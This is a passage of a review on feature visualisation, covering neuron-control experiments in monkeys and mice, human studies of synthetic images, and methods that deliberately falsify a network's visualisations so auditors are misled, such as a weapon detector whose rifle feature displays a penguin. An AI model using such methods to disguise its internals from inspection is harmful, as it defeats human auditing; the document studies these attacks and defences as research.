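| Stretch | 3 sites | 54 sites | 41 sites |
| One-hot | 21 sites | 33 sites | 19 sites |

The search counted as a failure if it found no image that the twin predicted would excite the target more than noise did. Adding the condition on the other sites made the search fail for a third of the targets, before any images were shown to a monkey. When the search succeeded, the target exceeded its natural maximum in 46% of cases, compared with 69% for the simpler goal.

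These counts cover only the target site. The 2018 account gives no overall figure for how little the other sites responded, only examples in which the one-hot images were more selective than the stretch images. It concludes that sites with overlapping receptive fields could be controlled partly, but not perfectly, independently. In 2019, Bashivan and colleagues called their independent control of whole populations unprecedented but "not yet perfect". The overlap makes this a harder test, because without it one could silence a site by leaving its part of the picture blank.

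Whole brain regions can be easier to separate. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) made images to maximise the predicted response of one region of the human visual cortex at a time, with no penalty on the others. When two volunteers viewed the images in a brain scanner, four of the five regions in each volunteer responded most to the images made for that region, although not every difference was statistically significant.

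### A budget for side effects

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues later measured the unintended changes as well as the intended one in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025). They worked in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the same visual pathway, and started from photographs instead of noise. They aimed to alter a photograph so that one site responded more strongly while the others responded as they would to the original.

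Let $\Delta_j$ be the predicted change in site $j$'s response. For a single target among $n$ sites, the search minimises

$$\Big(1 - \frac{\Delta_t}{1000}\Big)^2 + 10^6 \max(0,\; S - b), \qquad S = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq t} \Delta_j^2}$$

The first term rewards a larger change in the target, and 1,000 is a value that no site will reach. $S$ is the typical size of the side effects, and $b$ is a budget for them. There is no penalty below the budget, but above it the penalty outweighs everything else. Gaziv and colleagues measured changes in units of the standard deviation of responses to natural images, after a transformation that removes correlations between sites. They set $b$ between 0.1 and 0.5.

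The budget applies to the non-target sites together. With ten sites and a budget of 0.5, one of the nine non-target sites could change by 1.5 standard deviations without penalty if the other eight did not change.

Each experiment took two days. On the first day, a monkey saw at least 10,000 photographs. Overnight, the researchers fitted the twin and altered a new set of photographs. On the second day, they recorded the responses to the original and altered versions.

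In an example with seven sites and 50 photographs, the researchers targeted three sites in turn. The target sites' responses rose by an average of 5.4, 3.8 and 3.5 standard deviations, while the non-target sites typically changed little. The first site had responded to the original photographs with 54 to 294 spikes (electrical pulses) per second, and the altered photographs raised its average to 514.

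A broader test used populations of about ten sites, with targets that combined up to five sites. The intended change averaged 2.7 standard deviations and was 2.6 times as large as the side effects. Averaging the changes over many photographs before computing the ratio raised it to 4.9, because the side effects varied between photographs and partly cancelled out.

The twin had predicted better results, but even on the twin, the search found no alteration that worked when the budget was zero. Gaziv and colleagues attribute this to sites whose responses are correlated, so that one can't change without the other. In preliminary trials they also found it harder to lower a site's activity than to raise it, which is a problem for any objective that relies on suppression.

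Despite this degree of control, the altered photographs show a person little about what the target responds to, because they look almost identical to the originals. Searching with the twin found no single pattern that would raise the target's response whichever photograph it was added to. The quiet sites are also a tiny sample of the roughly ten million neurons in the inferior temporal cortex. The effect on the unrecorded neurons is unknown.

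### Clusters instead of single neurons

To avoid the problem of near-duplicate neurons, Burg and colleagues look for a stimulus that excites every neuron of one type and suppresses the other types. They call it a most discriminative stimulus.

For cluster $c$ among $K$ clusters, they maximise

$$J_c = \log \frac{\exp(\bar r_c(x_c)/\tau)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(\bar r_k(x_c)/\tau)}$$

where $x_c$ is the stimulus for cluster $c$, centred on each neuron's receptive field, and $\bar r_k$ is the average predicted response of the neurons in cluster $k$. This is log-softmax applied to cluster averages. Dividing by $K$ does not affect which stimulus is best, but it makes the score zero whenever all clusters respond equally, however many there are.

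The temperature $\tau$ rescales the responses before the softmax, and Burg and colleagues used 1.6. At that temperature, three clusters with average responses of 5, 4 and 0 get softmax weights of 0.63, 0.34 and 0.03. For the mouse retina, any value from 0.8 to 12.8 worked about equally well and gave five to seven clusters.

#### Finding the clusters

In much of the brain, nobody knows which neurons belong to the same type. Burg and colleagues therefore find the clusters and their stimuli together:

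1. Assign the neurons to a few clusters at random.
2. Optimise one stimulus for each cluster by gradient ascent on $J_c$.
3. Move each neuron to the cluster whose stimulus excites it most.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no neuron moves.
5. Split each cluster at random into smaller candidates, run the same procedure on them, and keep the new clusters if the average $J_c$ improves.
6. Stop when no further split helps.

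The clusters can start out random because small imbalances grow. If one cluster contains slightly more cells that respond to brightening, its stimulus will tend to brighten, and more such cells will join it in step 3.

They applied this method to three sets of recordings. The table's last column gives the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well different runs agree on the clusters. It is 1 for identical clusters and about 0 for chance agreement.

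| Recording | Neurons | Clusters | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse retina | 2,448 | 7 | 0.67 |
| Marmoset retina | 167 | 4 | 0.96 |
| Macaque V4 | 1,030 | 12 | 0.53 |

The mouse cells are retinal ganglion cells, which carry signals from the eye to the brain. They were a useful test because an established classification divided the cells in this dataset into 17 types. The seven clusters mostly corresponded to broader families, such as cells that respond to darkening or quickly to brightening. One cluster closely matched a single type, and its stimulus showed a colour contrast that the standard test stimuli had not revealed.

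The clustering found seven clusters instead of 17 partly because the twin poorly captured whether cells prefer movement in a particular direction, and some of the established types differ in this. Burg and colleagues checked this explanation with a separate program that assigns cells to the 17 types. When they withheld its information about direction and cell size, its accuracy fell from 79% to 49%, and it confused types that the clustering had merged.

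The V4 result is harder to check because there is no established list of types for V4. The recordings and the twin came from an earlier project, *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*. The journal eLife assessed that project's evidence as generally solid but asked for more controls to test how far the results depend on modelling choices.

#### Shorter recordings, in simulation

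Once the stimuli exist, a researcher can identify a new cell's cluster without building a new twin, by playing all the stimuli and noting which one excites the cell most. Each mouse stimulus is a 1.66-second video, so playing all seven stimuli nine times takes 1 minute 45 seconds, which is 27 seconds (20%) less than the standard test's 2 minutes 12 seconds. In a simulation with realistic noise, nine repeats identified the cluster more accurately than the standard test, which was right 73.5% of the time.

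The comparison favours the new stimuli because the twin's noise-free responses to the same videos defined the "correct" cluster. The simulated cells' responses were also the twin's predictions with noise added. Burg and colleagues did not show any of these stimuli to an animal or living retina. They point out that earlier studies used the same twins to make images for single neurons and confirmed the images' effects in real neurons, but those images only had to excite their targets, not suppress other neurons. The experiments in monkeys suggest that suppression is less reliable than excitation.

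Burg and colleagues present their stimuli as interpretable, and they can describe the retinal ones by colour, size and speed. The V4 stimuli show curves and textures, and Burg and colleagues concede that the function of a V4 cluster might be harder to put into words.

#### When one stimulus is not enough

Some retinal cells respond to both brightening and darkening, and a short video cannot easily show both. In a trial extension, Burg and colleagues optimised two stimuli for each cluster and multiplied the responses, so a cell scored well only if it responded to both. For one cluster, the two stimuli changed brightness in opposite directions, and that cluster consisted mainly of cells known to respond to both brightening and darkening.

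Another type of neuron fires steadily at rest and slows down in response to a visual stimulus. One suggestion for these cells is to search for the stimulus that suppresses their firing most.

### Neurons with one exciting and one suppressing feature

Such neurons are common in the visual cortex. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Franke and colleagues (2026) studied areas V1 and V4 in macaques and three visual areas in mice. They used digital twins to predict each macaque neuron's response to more than a million photographs. They looked at the photographs with the strongest and weakest predicted responses, and synthesised images for both extremes.

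If a neuron is silent at rest, the images that activate it least should have nothing in common, because any image that doesn't excite it will do. This was roughly true of neurons that responded to only a few photographs. Many other neurons fired steadily while the animal looked at a grey screen, so their activity could go down as well as up. For these neurons, the least activating images resembled one another about as much as the most activating images did. A V4 neuron might be excited by one kind of curve and suppressed by a particular texture. The two features were not simply opposites, and Franke and colleagues saw no consistent relation between them.

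Recordings support the existence of the suppressing features. Of the test photographs shown to the monkeys, the one that the twin predicted would evoke the weakest response usually pushed such a neuron below its resting level. The evidence for the synthetic suppressing images is weaker, because Franke and colleagues tested them only on other twins.

An eLife reviewer pointed out that the twin predicted only about half of the V4 neurons well and that nobody had measured the neurons' responses to the much larger set of photographs. Franke and colleagues replied that they had restricted the analysis to well-predicted neurons. The reviewer also doubted that the new term was a major conceptual advance, because earlier studies had already found suppression by particular natural images.

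Franke and colleagues measured how much knowing the image that excites a V4 neuron least, as well as the one that excites it most, helps predict its activity. They scored each of about 200,000 computer-generated pictures by its similarity to each of these two images, then used the two scores to predict the neuron's activity in the twin. For neurons that fired steadily, the scores explained only 23% of the variation on average, and replacing either image with a random one made the prediction significantly worse. For neurons with rare, strong responses, the scores explained only 13%, and the least exciting image made little difference.

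Suppressing features also matter when such a neuron is a rival, because an objective that keeps lowering the rival's response rewards adding its suppressing feature to the target's image, as with inhibition in artificial networks. The 2018 version of the one-hot goal holds the rival at its resting level instead, so adding the feature helps only if the image also contains something that excites the rival.

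## Whether people understand the synthetic images

An image can activate its target but not the rivals, in a network or in a monkey's brain, without helping a person work out what the target responds to. Whether it helps has to be tested with people. Researchers have run several such experiments since 2020, mostly on image classifiers, but most of the images they tested came from objectives that did not suppress any rivals.

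### Four measures of understanding

The most common test is prediction. Participants study a set of reference images for a unit, then look at two new photographs and decide which one activates the unit more. The network's activations determine the correct answer, and guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. If participants always answer correctly when they understand the unit and guess when they don't, then

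$$p = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = 2p - 1$$

where $p$ is the accuracy and $k$ is the share of questions in which they understood the unit. An accuracy of 75% would mean that they understood it half the time.

Participants can also be right for the wrong reason. Suppose a unit responds to branches and most photographs of branches in the dataset have a bird on them. Someone who thinks the unit detects birds will usually choose the correct photograph.

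Asking people to predict the effect of a change can expose this mistake. The experimenter covers the bird in one copy of a photograph and the branch in another, and asks which copy activates the unit more. A participant who mistakes the unit for a bird detector will choose the wrong copy. However, covering part of a photograph can't separate a feather's colour from its texture, and participants may do fairly well without any reference images by assuming that the network responds to the main object.

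Ratings of clarity are quicker to collect, and they work for hidden units that have no name. But they have no correct answer to be checked against, so a sharp picture of a dog would get a high rating even if the unit responded only to the grass behind it.

Free naming comes closest to what a researcher does with an unknown unit, because the participant gets no options or hints. However, the answers are hard to score. The experimenter can compare them with the category name for an output unit, but a hidden unit has no official name. In that case, the experimenter can measure only whether different people describe the images in the same way, and they may agree on a wrong description.

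### Synthetic images against photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reported the first prediction experiment on hidden units. It compared photographs with synthetic images made by the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues, using channels of GoogLeNet. Participants saw nine reference images that activated a channel strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The two photographs came from opposite ends of the channel's activation range, which made the task as easy as possible.

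Ten participants answered 82% of questions correctly with synthetic reference images and 92% with photographs. Without reference images, accuracy was close to the chance level of 50%. By the formula above, participants understood the channel in 64% of the questions with synthetic images and 84% with photographs. With photographs, they were also more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds sooner.

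A second experiment with 23 participants varied the number of reference images. With a single strongly activating image, accuracy was about 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. With the full set of eighteen, it was 72% and 91%, so the extra images helped much more when they were photographs. Participants in the first experiment scored 82% with the same full set of synthetic images, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain with groups this small, but accuracy was higher with photographs in both experiments.

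Borowski and colleagues also tested whether lack of training or an unlucky choice of channels could explain the synthetic images' weaker results. People who knew about neural networks did no better than those who did not. Accuracy was only slightly higher on channels that Olah and colleagues had singled out as especially easy to interpret than on random channels, and the difference was not statistically significant.

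Some participants found the synthetic images intuitive, others could not connect them with anything they knew, and a few called them exhausting. Practice significantly improved the ratings for only one of three channels. The experimenters were often surprised that participants had chosen correctly and could not say how they had done it, which illustrates that a correct prediction reveals little about the reasoning behind it.

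One objection is that photographs had an unfair advantage because the questions also used photographs. Participants could have matched colours and backgrounds without forming any idea of the concept. Borowski and colleagues reply that these explanations are meant to predict how a network behaves on natural images. That is a good reason to use photographs in the questions, but participants could still have matched the images by overall resemblance.

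### Predicting the effect of covering something

Supporters of synthetic images also argue that optimisation isolates what causes a unit to respond, whereas a photograph includes incidental details. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), with 323 crowd workers and two experts, who were the lead authors. Each question used two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel, with a 90 × 90 pixel square covering a different place in each copy. One square was placed where it lowered the activation most, and the other where it lowered it least. Participants chose the copy they expected to activate the channel more, with a chance level of 50%.

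Five groups of 50 crowd workers saw different reference images:

| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both kinds, or partly blurred photographs | 66–67% |

Every kind of reference image was better than none, and no kind was significantly better than the others. The experts' scores were only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers', so lack of effort does not explain the result.

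Without references, people scored 60% by ordinary guessing. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would give 63%, as would always choosing the copy where the square hid the plainest region. People who saw the synthetic images therefore scored about 4 points higher than someone could by following either rule and ignoring the unit.

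The blurred photographs are the most informative comparison. Everything in them was out of focus except the patch that most affected the channel, so participants could see exactly where to look, but they still did no better. Knowing where the cause is in one picture does not seem to be enough to recognise it in another, and some channels may not respond to any property that people can easily recognise.

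Results differed more between units than between kinds of reference image. One easy unit appeared to respond to yellow and black, while accuracy for another unit was clearly below chance. Accuracy tended to rise with the difference in activation between the two copies, so some errors probably occurred where moving the square hardly changed the activation. A square of fixed size also covers some features badly, which limits the accuracy anyone could reach.

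Participants who saw synthetic images also agreed with one another relatively little. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that people take more consistent information from natural images because they are more used to them. This hypothesis matters for contrastive images, which can look even less familiar than plain ones.

### Larger models and harder questions

By 2023, image models were far more accurate than GoogLeNet, and their units might also have become easier to understand. A larger network has room for more concepts, so fewer of them might have to share a unit. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the prediction test with more than 1,900 participants, nine models and 767 units. They collected over 130,000 answers and used the 76,000 that passed their quality checks. Thirty people judged each unit,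 and the chance level was again 50%.

With photographs as references, accuracy was about 80% for all nine models. None of the newer models was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, even though the largest had 89 million weights and GoogLeNet has 6.8 million. Training on 400 million pictures instead of about one million did not help either.

Synthetic images were less helpful than photographs for every model on which Zimmermann and colleagues tested both. They left out the vision transformers because they knew of no well-justified way to make synthetic images for them. People's accuracy with synthetic images tended to be lower for models that were better classifiers. The best results came from GoogLeNet and from a ResNet-50 trained to resist small malicious changes to its input. Such training removes many of the noise patterns that would otherwise activate a unit. It improved the synthetic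 images significantly, but they were still far less helpful than photographs.

Weak activation can't explain the gap, because Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the search for each unit until the synthetic images activated it at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset did. An image can therefore activate a unit strongly and still do little to help people understand what the unit responds to.

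They then made the questions slightly harder for two of the models by using photographs from the 1st and 99th percentiles of activation instead of the most extreme ones. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit strongly, since only 10,000 in a collection of a million would activate it more. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references and came close to 50% with synthetic images. Participants had evidently learned to recognise the extremes but not much about the rest of the unit's behaviour.

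These photographs may have activated the units for a different reason from the references, which would have made the question unfair. Zimmermann and colleagues answer that the activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, with no separate group at the top. This makes it less likely that the units behaved in two distinct ways, but does not rule it out. A unit that responds strongly to tennis balls and a little less to tennis courts could also produce a smooth curve.

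The sample of units was also limited. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), a newer comparison of vision models, points out that about 80 units per model is a small fraction of the thousands a typical model has. It uses sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons.

### VITAL and the newer synthesis methods

All three of these experiments used versions of the 2017 method, so they don't show how well people understand images made with stronger priors. Görgün and colleagues asked 58 volunteers to judge the images from VITAL, which matches the activations of real reference images, and from competing methods. The tasks became harder as the volunteers received less help:

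1. See a word and a synthetic image for that category, and rate from 1 to 5 how well the image reflects the word.
2. See the photographs that activate a hidden neuron most, and rate from 1 to 5 how well a synthetic image reflects them.
3. See only a synthetic image, and describe it in a word or a short phrase.

In the two rating tasks, VITAL's images received a 4 or a 5 roughly ten times as often as those of the other methods. The word shown in the first task reveals the answer, since someone who has just read "hamburger" will look for a hamburger. The second task favours VITAL because the volunteers compared its images with the same kind of patches that it uses as references, so a method that copied one of the photographs would have received the top rating.

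Naming is the most convincing of the three tasks because it contains no hint. Görgün and colleagues converted each description and the correct category name into vectors and measured their similarity. The median similarity was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for MACO or DeepInversion. The weakest 5% of descriptions started at a similarity of nearly 0.5 for VITAL and 0.25 for the others. But each volunteer named only nine images, all of which showed categories such as "espresso". The result does not show whether people could name the concept of a hidden unit, which is where researchers most need help.

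Görgün and colleagues also ran a multiple-choice test with 42 participants. They took the protocol from the covering experiment of 2021, which offers two options. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes how the developers of MACO had already used that protocol on output units of three networks. The new test covered four categories and nine hidden neurons of ResNet50, and Görgün and colleagues published these accuracies:

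| Method | Categories | Hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | not applicable |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Fourier | 90.5% | 87.3% |

The differences are smaller than they look. The percentages for hidden neurons fit 120, 112 and 110 correct answers out of 126 (three neurons per method for each participant), which would put VITAL eight answers ahead of MACO. The Fourier method is essentially the one that reached 67% in 2021, so the neurons or the questions must have been easier this time. Accuracies from different experiments are therefore not comparable, and because Görgün and colleagues compared only synthetic methods, their results don't show that VITAL works as well as photographs.

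### Rating images of sparse-autoencoder features

Zhou and colleagues illustrated 100 features of a sparse autoencoder variant with MACO, the prompt-based method DiffExplainer and their own diffusion method, EnergyDPS. For each feature and method, a rater saw four images in a grid without knowing which method had produced them. The rater wrote down what the images had in common and scored how clearly it was visible, from 1 (no shared concept really visible) to 4 (very clear). The raters were four humans and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and a small version of Gemini 3.

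The average human scores that Zhou and colleagues report are 1.92 for MACO, 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 2.92 for EnergyDPS. They also list the raters separately:

| Rater | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Human 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
| Human 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
| Human 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini 3 | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

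All six raters preferred EnergyDPS, which is good evidence that its images are the clearest of the three. How much clearer they are is less certain, because Human 3 gave almost every MACO grid the lowest possible score, while Human 1 found MACO nearly as clear as EnergyDPS. On a plain average across all four people, EnergyDPS leads MACO by 0.86 points, but without Human 3 the lead is 0.30. The plain averages are 2.88 for EnergyDPS, 2.02 for MACO and 1.79 for DiffExplainer. These differ a little from the reported averages and put MACO ahead of DiffExplainer, so the reported difference of 0.03 between those two methods is not evidence that either is clearer.

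Zhou and colleagues also measured how much the written descriptions varied, giving more weight to those with higher scores. EnergyDPS had the least variation (0.25, against 0.26 for DiffExplainer and 0.29 for MACO), so raters interpreted its images in slightly more similar ways.

These ratings only compare synthetic methods with one another. The raters did not predict which new photographs would activate a feature, and nobody rated photographs on the same scale. A diffusion model that drew four clear pictures of the same dog would get a 4 even if the feature responded to something else in those pictures. A rating of 2.92 therefore reflects how easy the images are to interpret more than whether the interpretation is correct.

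#### Neurons against features

In a smaller trial, Zhou and colleagues used the same scale to compare neurons with sparse-autoencoder features. They picked 100 of each at random, made four images per unit with EnergyDPS, and had GPT-5.4 score them. Neurons averaged 2.24 and features averaged 2.90. If a score above 2.5 counts as a success (a 3 or a 4, since scores are whole numbers), 28% of neurons and 74% of features succeeded.

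This is a large difference, and it supports the common view that features are easier to read. But the result comes from a single AI judge and a single way of making images. The scale also gives higher scores to grids whose images share one concept. If a neuron responds to both burritos and dogs, EnergyDPS may produce two images of each, and the grid gets a low score even though a person could easily describe both meanings. A fairer comparison would also count units for which people can name each of several meanings.

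### Computers in place of human judges

Testing people is expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposed simulating the prediction test on a computer. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduced a score for single units that needs no participants.

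The method replaces the person with a measure of how similar two images look. The simulated participant answers a question correctly if the strongly activating photograph looks more like the strongly activating references than the other photograph does. The score correlates well with the human results. *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, another presentation of the same work, shows that the score also ranks the models from the 2023 experiment much as people did.

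A similarity measure suits this test because people may also solve it by similarity. Like people, the measure can select the right photograph without identifying the cause. It may also work well for comparing two photographs but badly for comparing a photograph with a synthetic image, so anyone using it to score synthetic images should first compare its results with human answers to the same questions.

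*Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) gives reason for caution about automatic evaluation. It compared automatic and human evaluations of methods that explain single predictions, and found that the automatic metrics did not clearly separate the methods or reflect what mattered to people. However, it studied a different kind of explanation and used older metrics. In the ratings of EnergyDPS, the two AI raters agreed with all four people about the best method. The AI raters disagreed about the next best, but so did the people.

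### Whether suppressing rivals helps the reader

Nguyen and colleagues state in their 2019 survey that selective images are "more interpretable" because they contain only features that belong to the target. They report no test of this with people. It is an open question whether a contrastive objective helps people understand the images, because no published experiment appears to have changed only the term that suppresses rival concepts and then measured what people understood.

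Suppressing similar concepts could help people identify what a unit detects. A reader who sees only the features a hartebeest shares with an impala, such as fur, legs and horns, would probably conclude that the unit detects antelopes. If the objective penalises "impala", the remaining features should point to the hartebeest.

A rival penalty could make the images harder to understand, because people recognise things by the features that the concepts share. Fur and legs help people see that a picture shows an animal, and horns of a particular shape are hard to interpret without a head beneath them. Relevance weighting left VITAL's mushroom without its stem, which made it harder to understand, and a rival penalty could have a similar effect on an antelope. Any content that the search added to inhibit the rival could confuse people further.

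Existing experiments offer only indirect evidence on whether suppressing other concepts helps people understand the images. Volunteers found VITAL's images easier to name than DeepInversion's, even though DeepInversion's classification loss suppresses the other categories and VITAL's objective does not. Suppression therefore does not guarantee a readable image, but the comparison does not show that it did harm, because the two methods also have very different priors.

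Borowski and colleagues found that people did better when they saw weakly activating images next to strongly activating ones, and three participants stressed how much the weakly activating images had helped. People can evidently use a contrast, but in that experiment the contrast was between separate pictures, and it showed what fails to activate the target rather than what activates a rival concept.

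Nor would the usual prediction test have revealed a benefit. Its second photograph comes from the bottom of the target's range, so it usually looks nothing like the first. Choosing between a hartebeest and a teapot takes no knowledge of what distinguishes a hartebeest from an impala. Suppose that 90% of people recognise an antelope in the plain image and that only 60% can make sense of the selective one, but that those who do also notice the hartebeest's particular horns. Everyone else guesses. The invented numbers lead to these accuracies:

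| Photographs to choose between | Plain image | Selective image |
|---|---|---|
| Hartebeest and teapot | 95% | 80% |
| Hartebeest and impala | 50% | 80% |

The plain image works best in the easy test but is useless in the difficult one. Both sides of the argument could therefore be right, depending on what the reader wants to know. Someone who has no idea what a unit does first needs an image they can recognise, while someone who already knows that it has to do with antelopes needs to see what distinguishes it from other units.

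An experiment with existing methods could settle the matter. One group of participants would see images made with the weight of the rival penalty set to zero, and another would see images made with it above zero, using the same units, prior and random starting images. Half of the questions would pair the target with an unrelated photograph and half with a close rival. A third group could see both kinds of image side by side, in case the image made without the penalty supplies context that the other lacks. All the images would have to activate the target about equally, because otherwise a weaker response could explain a difference between the groups.

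Zimmermann and colleagues, planning their 2023 experiment, regarded a difference of 10 percentage points as large enough to matter in practice. They calculated that detecting it would take about 86 units for each model, with 30 answers per unit, or roughly 2,600 answers for each group and each type of question. Some units are much easier than others, so showing the same units to every group would probably reduce the number needed by keeping that variation out of the comparison.

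## Whether the images describe the network truthfully

Researchers call a visualisation faithful if it reflects what a unit responds to in normal use. A clear image that strongly activates the unit can still be unfaithful, and will then mislead even a reader who understands the image perfectly. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks whose visualisations are deliberately false, then looked for a milder form of the problem in an ordinary network.

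### A feather unit that shows a doughnut

They began with GoogLeNet and its output unit for "feather". Their aim was a replacement unit that responds to feathers in photographs but produces a picture of a doughnut when someone visualises it. The replacement combines the activation $F$ of the feather unit, the activation $D$ of the doughnut unit, and the output $E$ of a small added classifier, which is 1 for a natural image and 0 for a synthetic one:

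$$B = \max(0,\, D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\, F + kE - k), \qquad A = B + C$$

Here $A$ is the new unit's activation and $k$ is a constant larger than any activation. Suppose $k = 100$, $D = 3$ and $F = 8$. For a photograph, $B$ is 0 and $C$ is 8, so the new unit copies the feather unit. For a synthetic image, $B$ is 3 and $C$ is 0, so it copies the doughnut unit, and gradient ascent produces an image of a doughnut.

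The classifier can easily tell synthetic images from photographs, because the search starts from noise and never passes through anything that resembles a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues trained it on about 1.28 million photographs and 472,500 synthetic images, including unfinished ones from many stages of the search. It classified 99.49% of new images correctly. They then altered the network so that the search for each unit in the last layer produced the picture belonging to the unit 100 places away. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A small change to the circuit could make the search produce the Mona Lisa for a unit instead.

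Another method needs no classifier. Synthetic images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph, so Geirhos and colleagues added units that stay inactive until the activation exceeds the highest they had recorded for a photograph. Above that level, the added units dominate the search. The search then produced almost the same image for all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50, and the network's accuracy did not change. In a ResNet-50 trained to resist small malicious changes to its input, the activations for synthetic images and photographs were closer together, and the manipulation lowered accuracy from 63.9% to 63.8%.

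### Manipulation without added parts

Anyone who inspects the architecture could find these additions, but Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) changed only the weights in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*. They retrained a network so that the search ends at a chosen picture, with another term in the training loss to keep the activations for real images close to their old values. After retraining, the visualisation of a ResNet-50's "wolf spider" unit had the eyes and fur pattern of a Dalmatian, and the network's accuracy had fallen from 76.1% to 75.1%.

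They also deliberately built a weapon detector that classified assault rifles as harmless. An auditor who visualised its features would normally see a rifle, find that the feature counted towards "non-weapon", and discover the flaw. After the manipulation, the image showed a penguin instead, although the feature still separated rifles from other images just as well as before.

As a defence, Bareeva and colleagues propose looking at the real images that activate the unit most. Judging from their overlap scores, about 91 of the rifle feature's top 100 images and about 72 of the wolf spider unit's remained there after the manipulation. No penguin appeared among the rifle feature's top 100, but a Dalmatian became the wolf spider unit's top image.

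Real examples can also be manipulated. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues replaced the top images for channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer while reducing accuracy by less than half a percentage point (*Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, 2023). Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky changed the synthetic images and the top real images together, so comparing the two would not have exposed the change (*From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, 2024).

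This combined attack gave most channels in the layer the same pictures, which anyone browsing the whole layer would notice. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the ranking of images by activation also stayed fairly similar overall, so a sample from the full range of activations would have shown more about a channel's normal behaviour than its top few images did. Bareeva and colleagues add that the attack does not explicitly preserve the network's internal activations, so it may have changed what the channels do as well as their pictures.

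### Different paths through an ordinary network

All these manipulations require control over the network, and most developers have no reason to deceive anyone. Geirhos and colleagues therefore asked whether an unaltered GoogLeNet also processes synthetic and natural images differently. If a synthetic image of a cat explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do in the layers before the output.

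They made ten images for each of ten random classes with the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues. In each layer, they computed the rank correlation $r$ between the activations for two images, then placed the synthetic images on a scale:

$$\frac{r_{\text{synthetic}} - r_{\text{different}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{different}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{same}}$ compares photographs of one class, $r_{\text{different}}$ compares photographs of different classes, and $r_{\text{synthetic}}$ compares synthetic images with photographs of the same class. A value of 1 means a synthetic cat resembles a photographed cat as much as another photographed cat does, and a value of 0 means it resembles a photographed cat no more than a photographed aeroplane does.

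The values were close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Different colours and textures could explain a gap in the earliest layers, but the gap extended into layers that supposedly detect parts of objects.

A reviewer suggested that any unusual image might fail this test. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the test with photographs from two other collections, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class from these collections were still much more similar to each other than synthetic images were to photographs. An ordinary change of dataset is therefore not enough to explain the result.

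The result covers the output units of one network and one older synthesis method, and newer methods may do better. Görgün and colleagues mapped the late-layer activations of photographs and synthesised images of five dog breeds onto a plane, where the photographs formed five clusters. The images from the Fourier-based methods all fell at a single point away from the clusters, while VITAL's fell in the middle of the right ones. DeepInversion's images also fell in the right clusters, although people would struggle to see a dog in them. As with the FID scores, some of the agreement between these last two methods' images and the photographs is built into the methods.

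An image can also pass such a test and still mislead. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects grass in a dataset where every cow stands on grass. A realistic picture of a cow in a meadow would activate the same units as the photographs, but a reader would name the unit "cow". Fel and colleagues' plausibility score has the same weakness, because it measures how far a synthetic image lies from real images of its class in the network's intermediate layers.

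### What a maximum can establish

Better synthesis cannot remove the problem entirely, because units that peak at the same input can respond very differently to other inputs. Suppose units P and Q each take a single input, and the activation of each increases from 0 to 1 as its input increases from 0 to 1. At an input of 0.5, P's activation is only 0.01, while Q's is already 0.99. Their visualisations are still identical, because both activations are lowest at an input of 0 and highest at an input of 1.

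Geirhos and colleagues proved that this can happen with neural networks in general. Suppose someone knows which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest activations, knows both activations, and wants to predict the activation for any other input. Guessing the midpoint is never wrong by more than half the range. No other rule can guarantee a smaller error, because for every unit there is another with the same visualisation for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range. Knowing that the function from inputs to activations only ever rises, or that it consists of straight pieces, doesn't help. In these cases, no rule can even guarantee a correct prediction of whether the activation is nearer the highest or the lowest value.

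The images are guaranteed to describe a function truthfully if it is constant or is a straight line with one input. If a function is known to change slowly enough, they also show whether its response to a given input is nearer its maximum or its minimum. The argument also applies to real images, since two units can share their five or ten strongest images and still respond differently to similar images.

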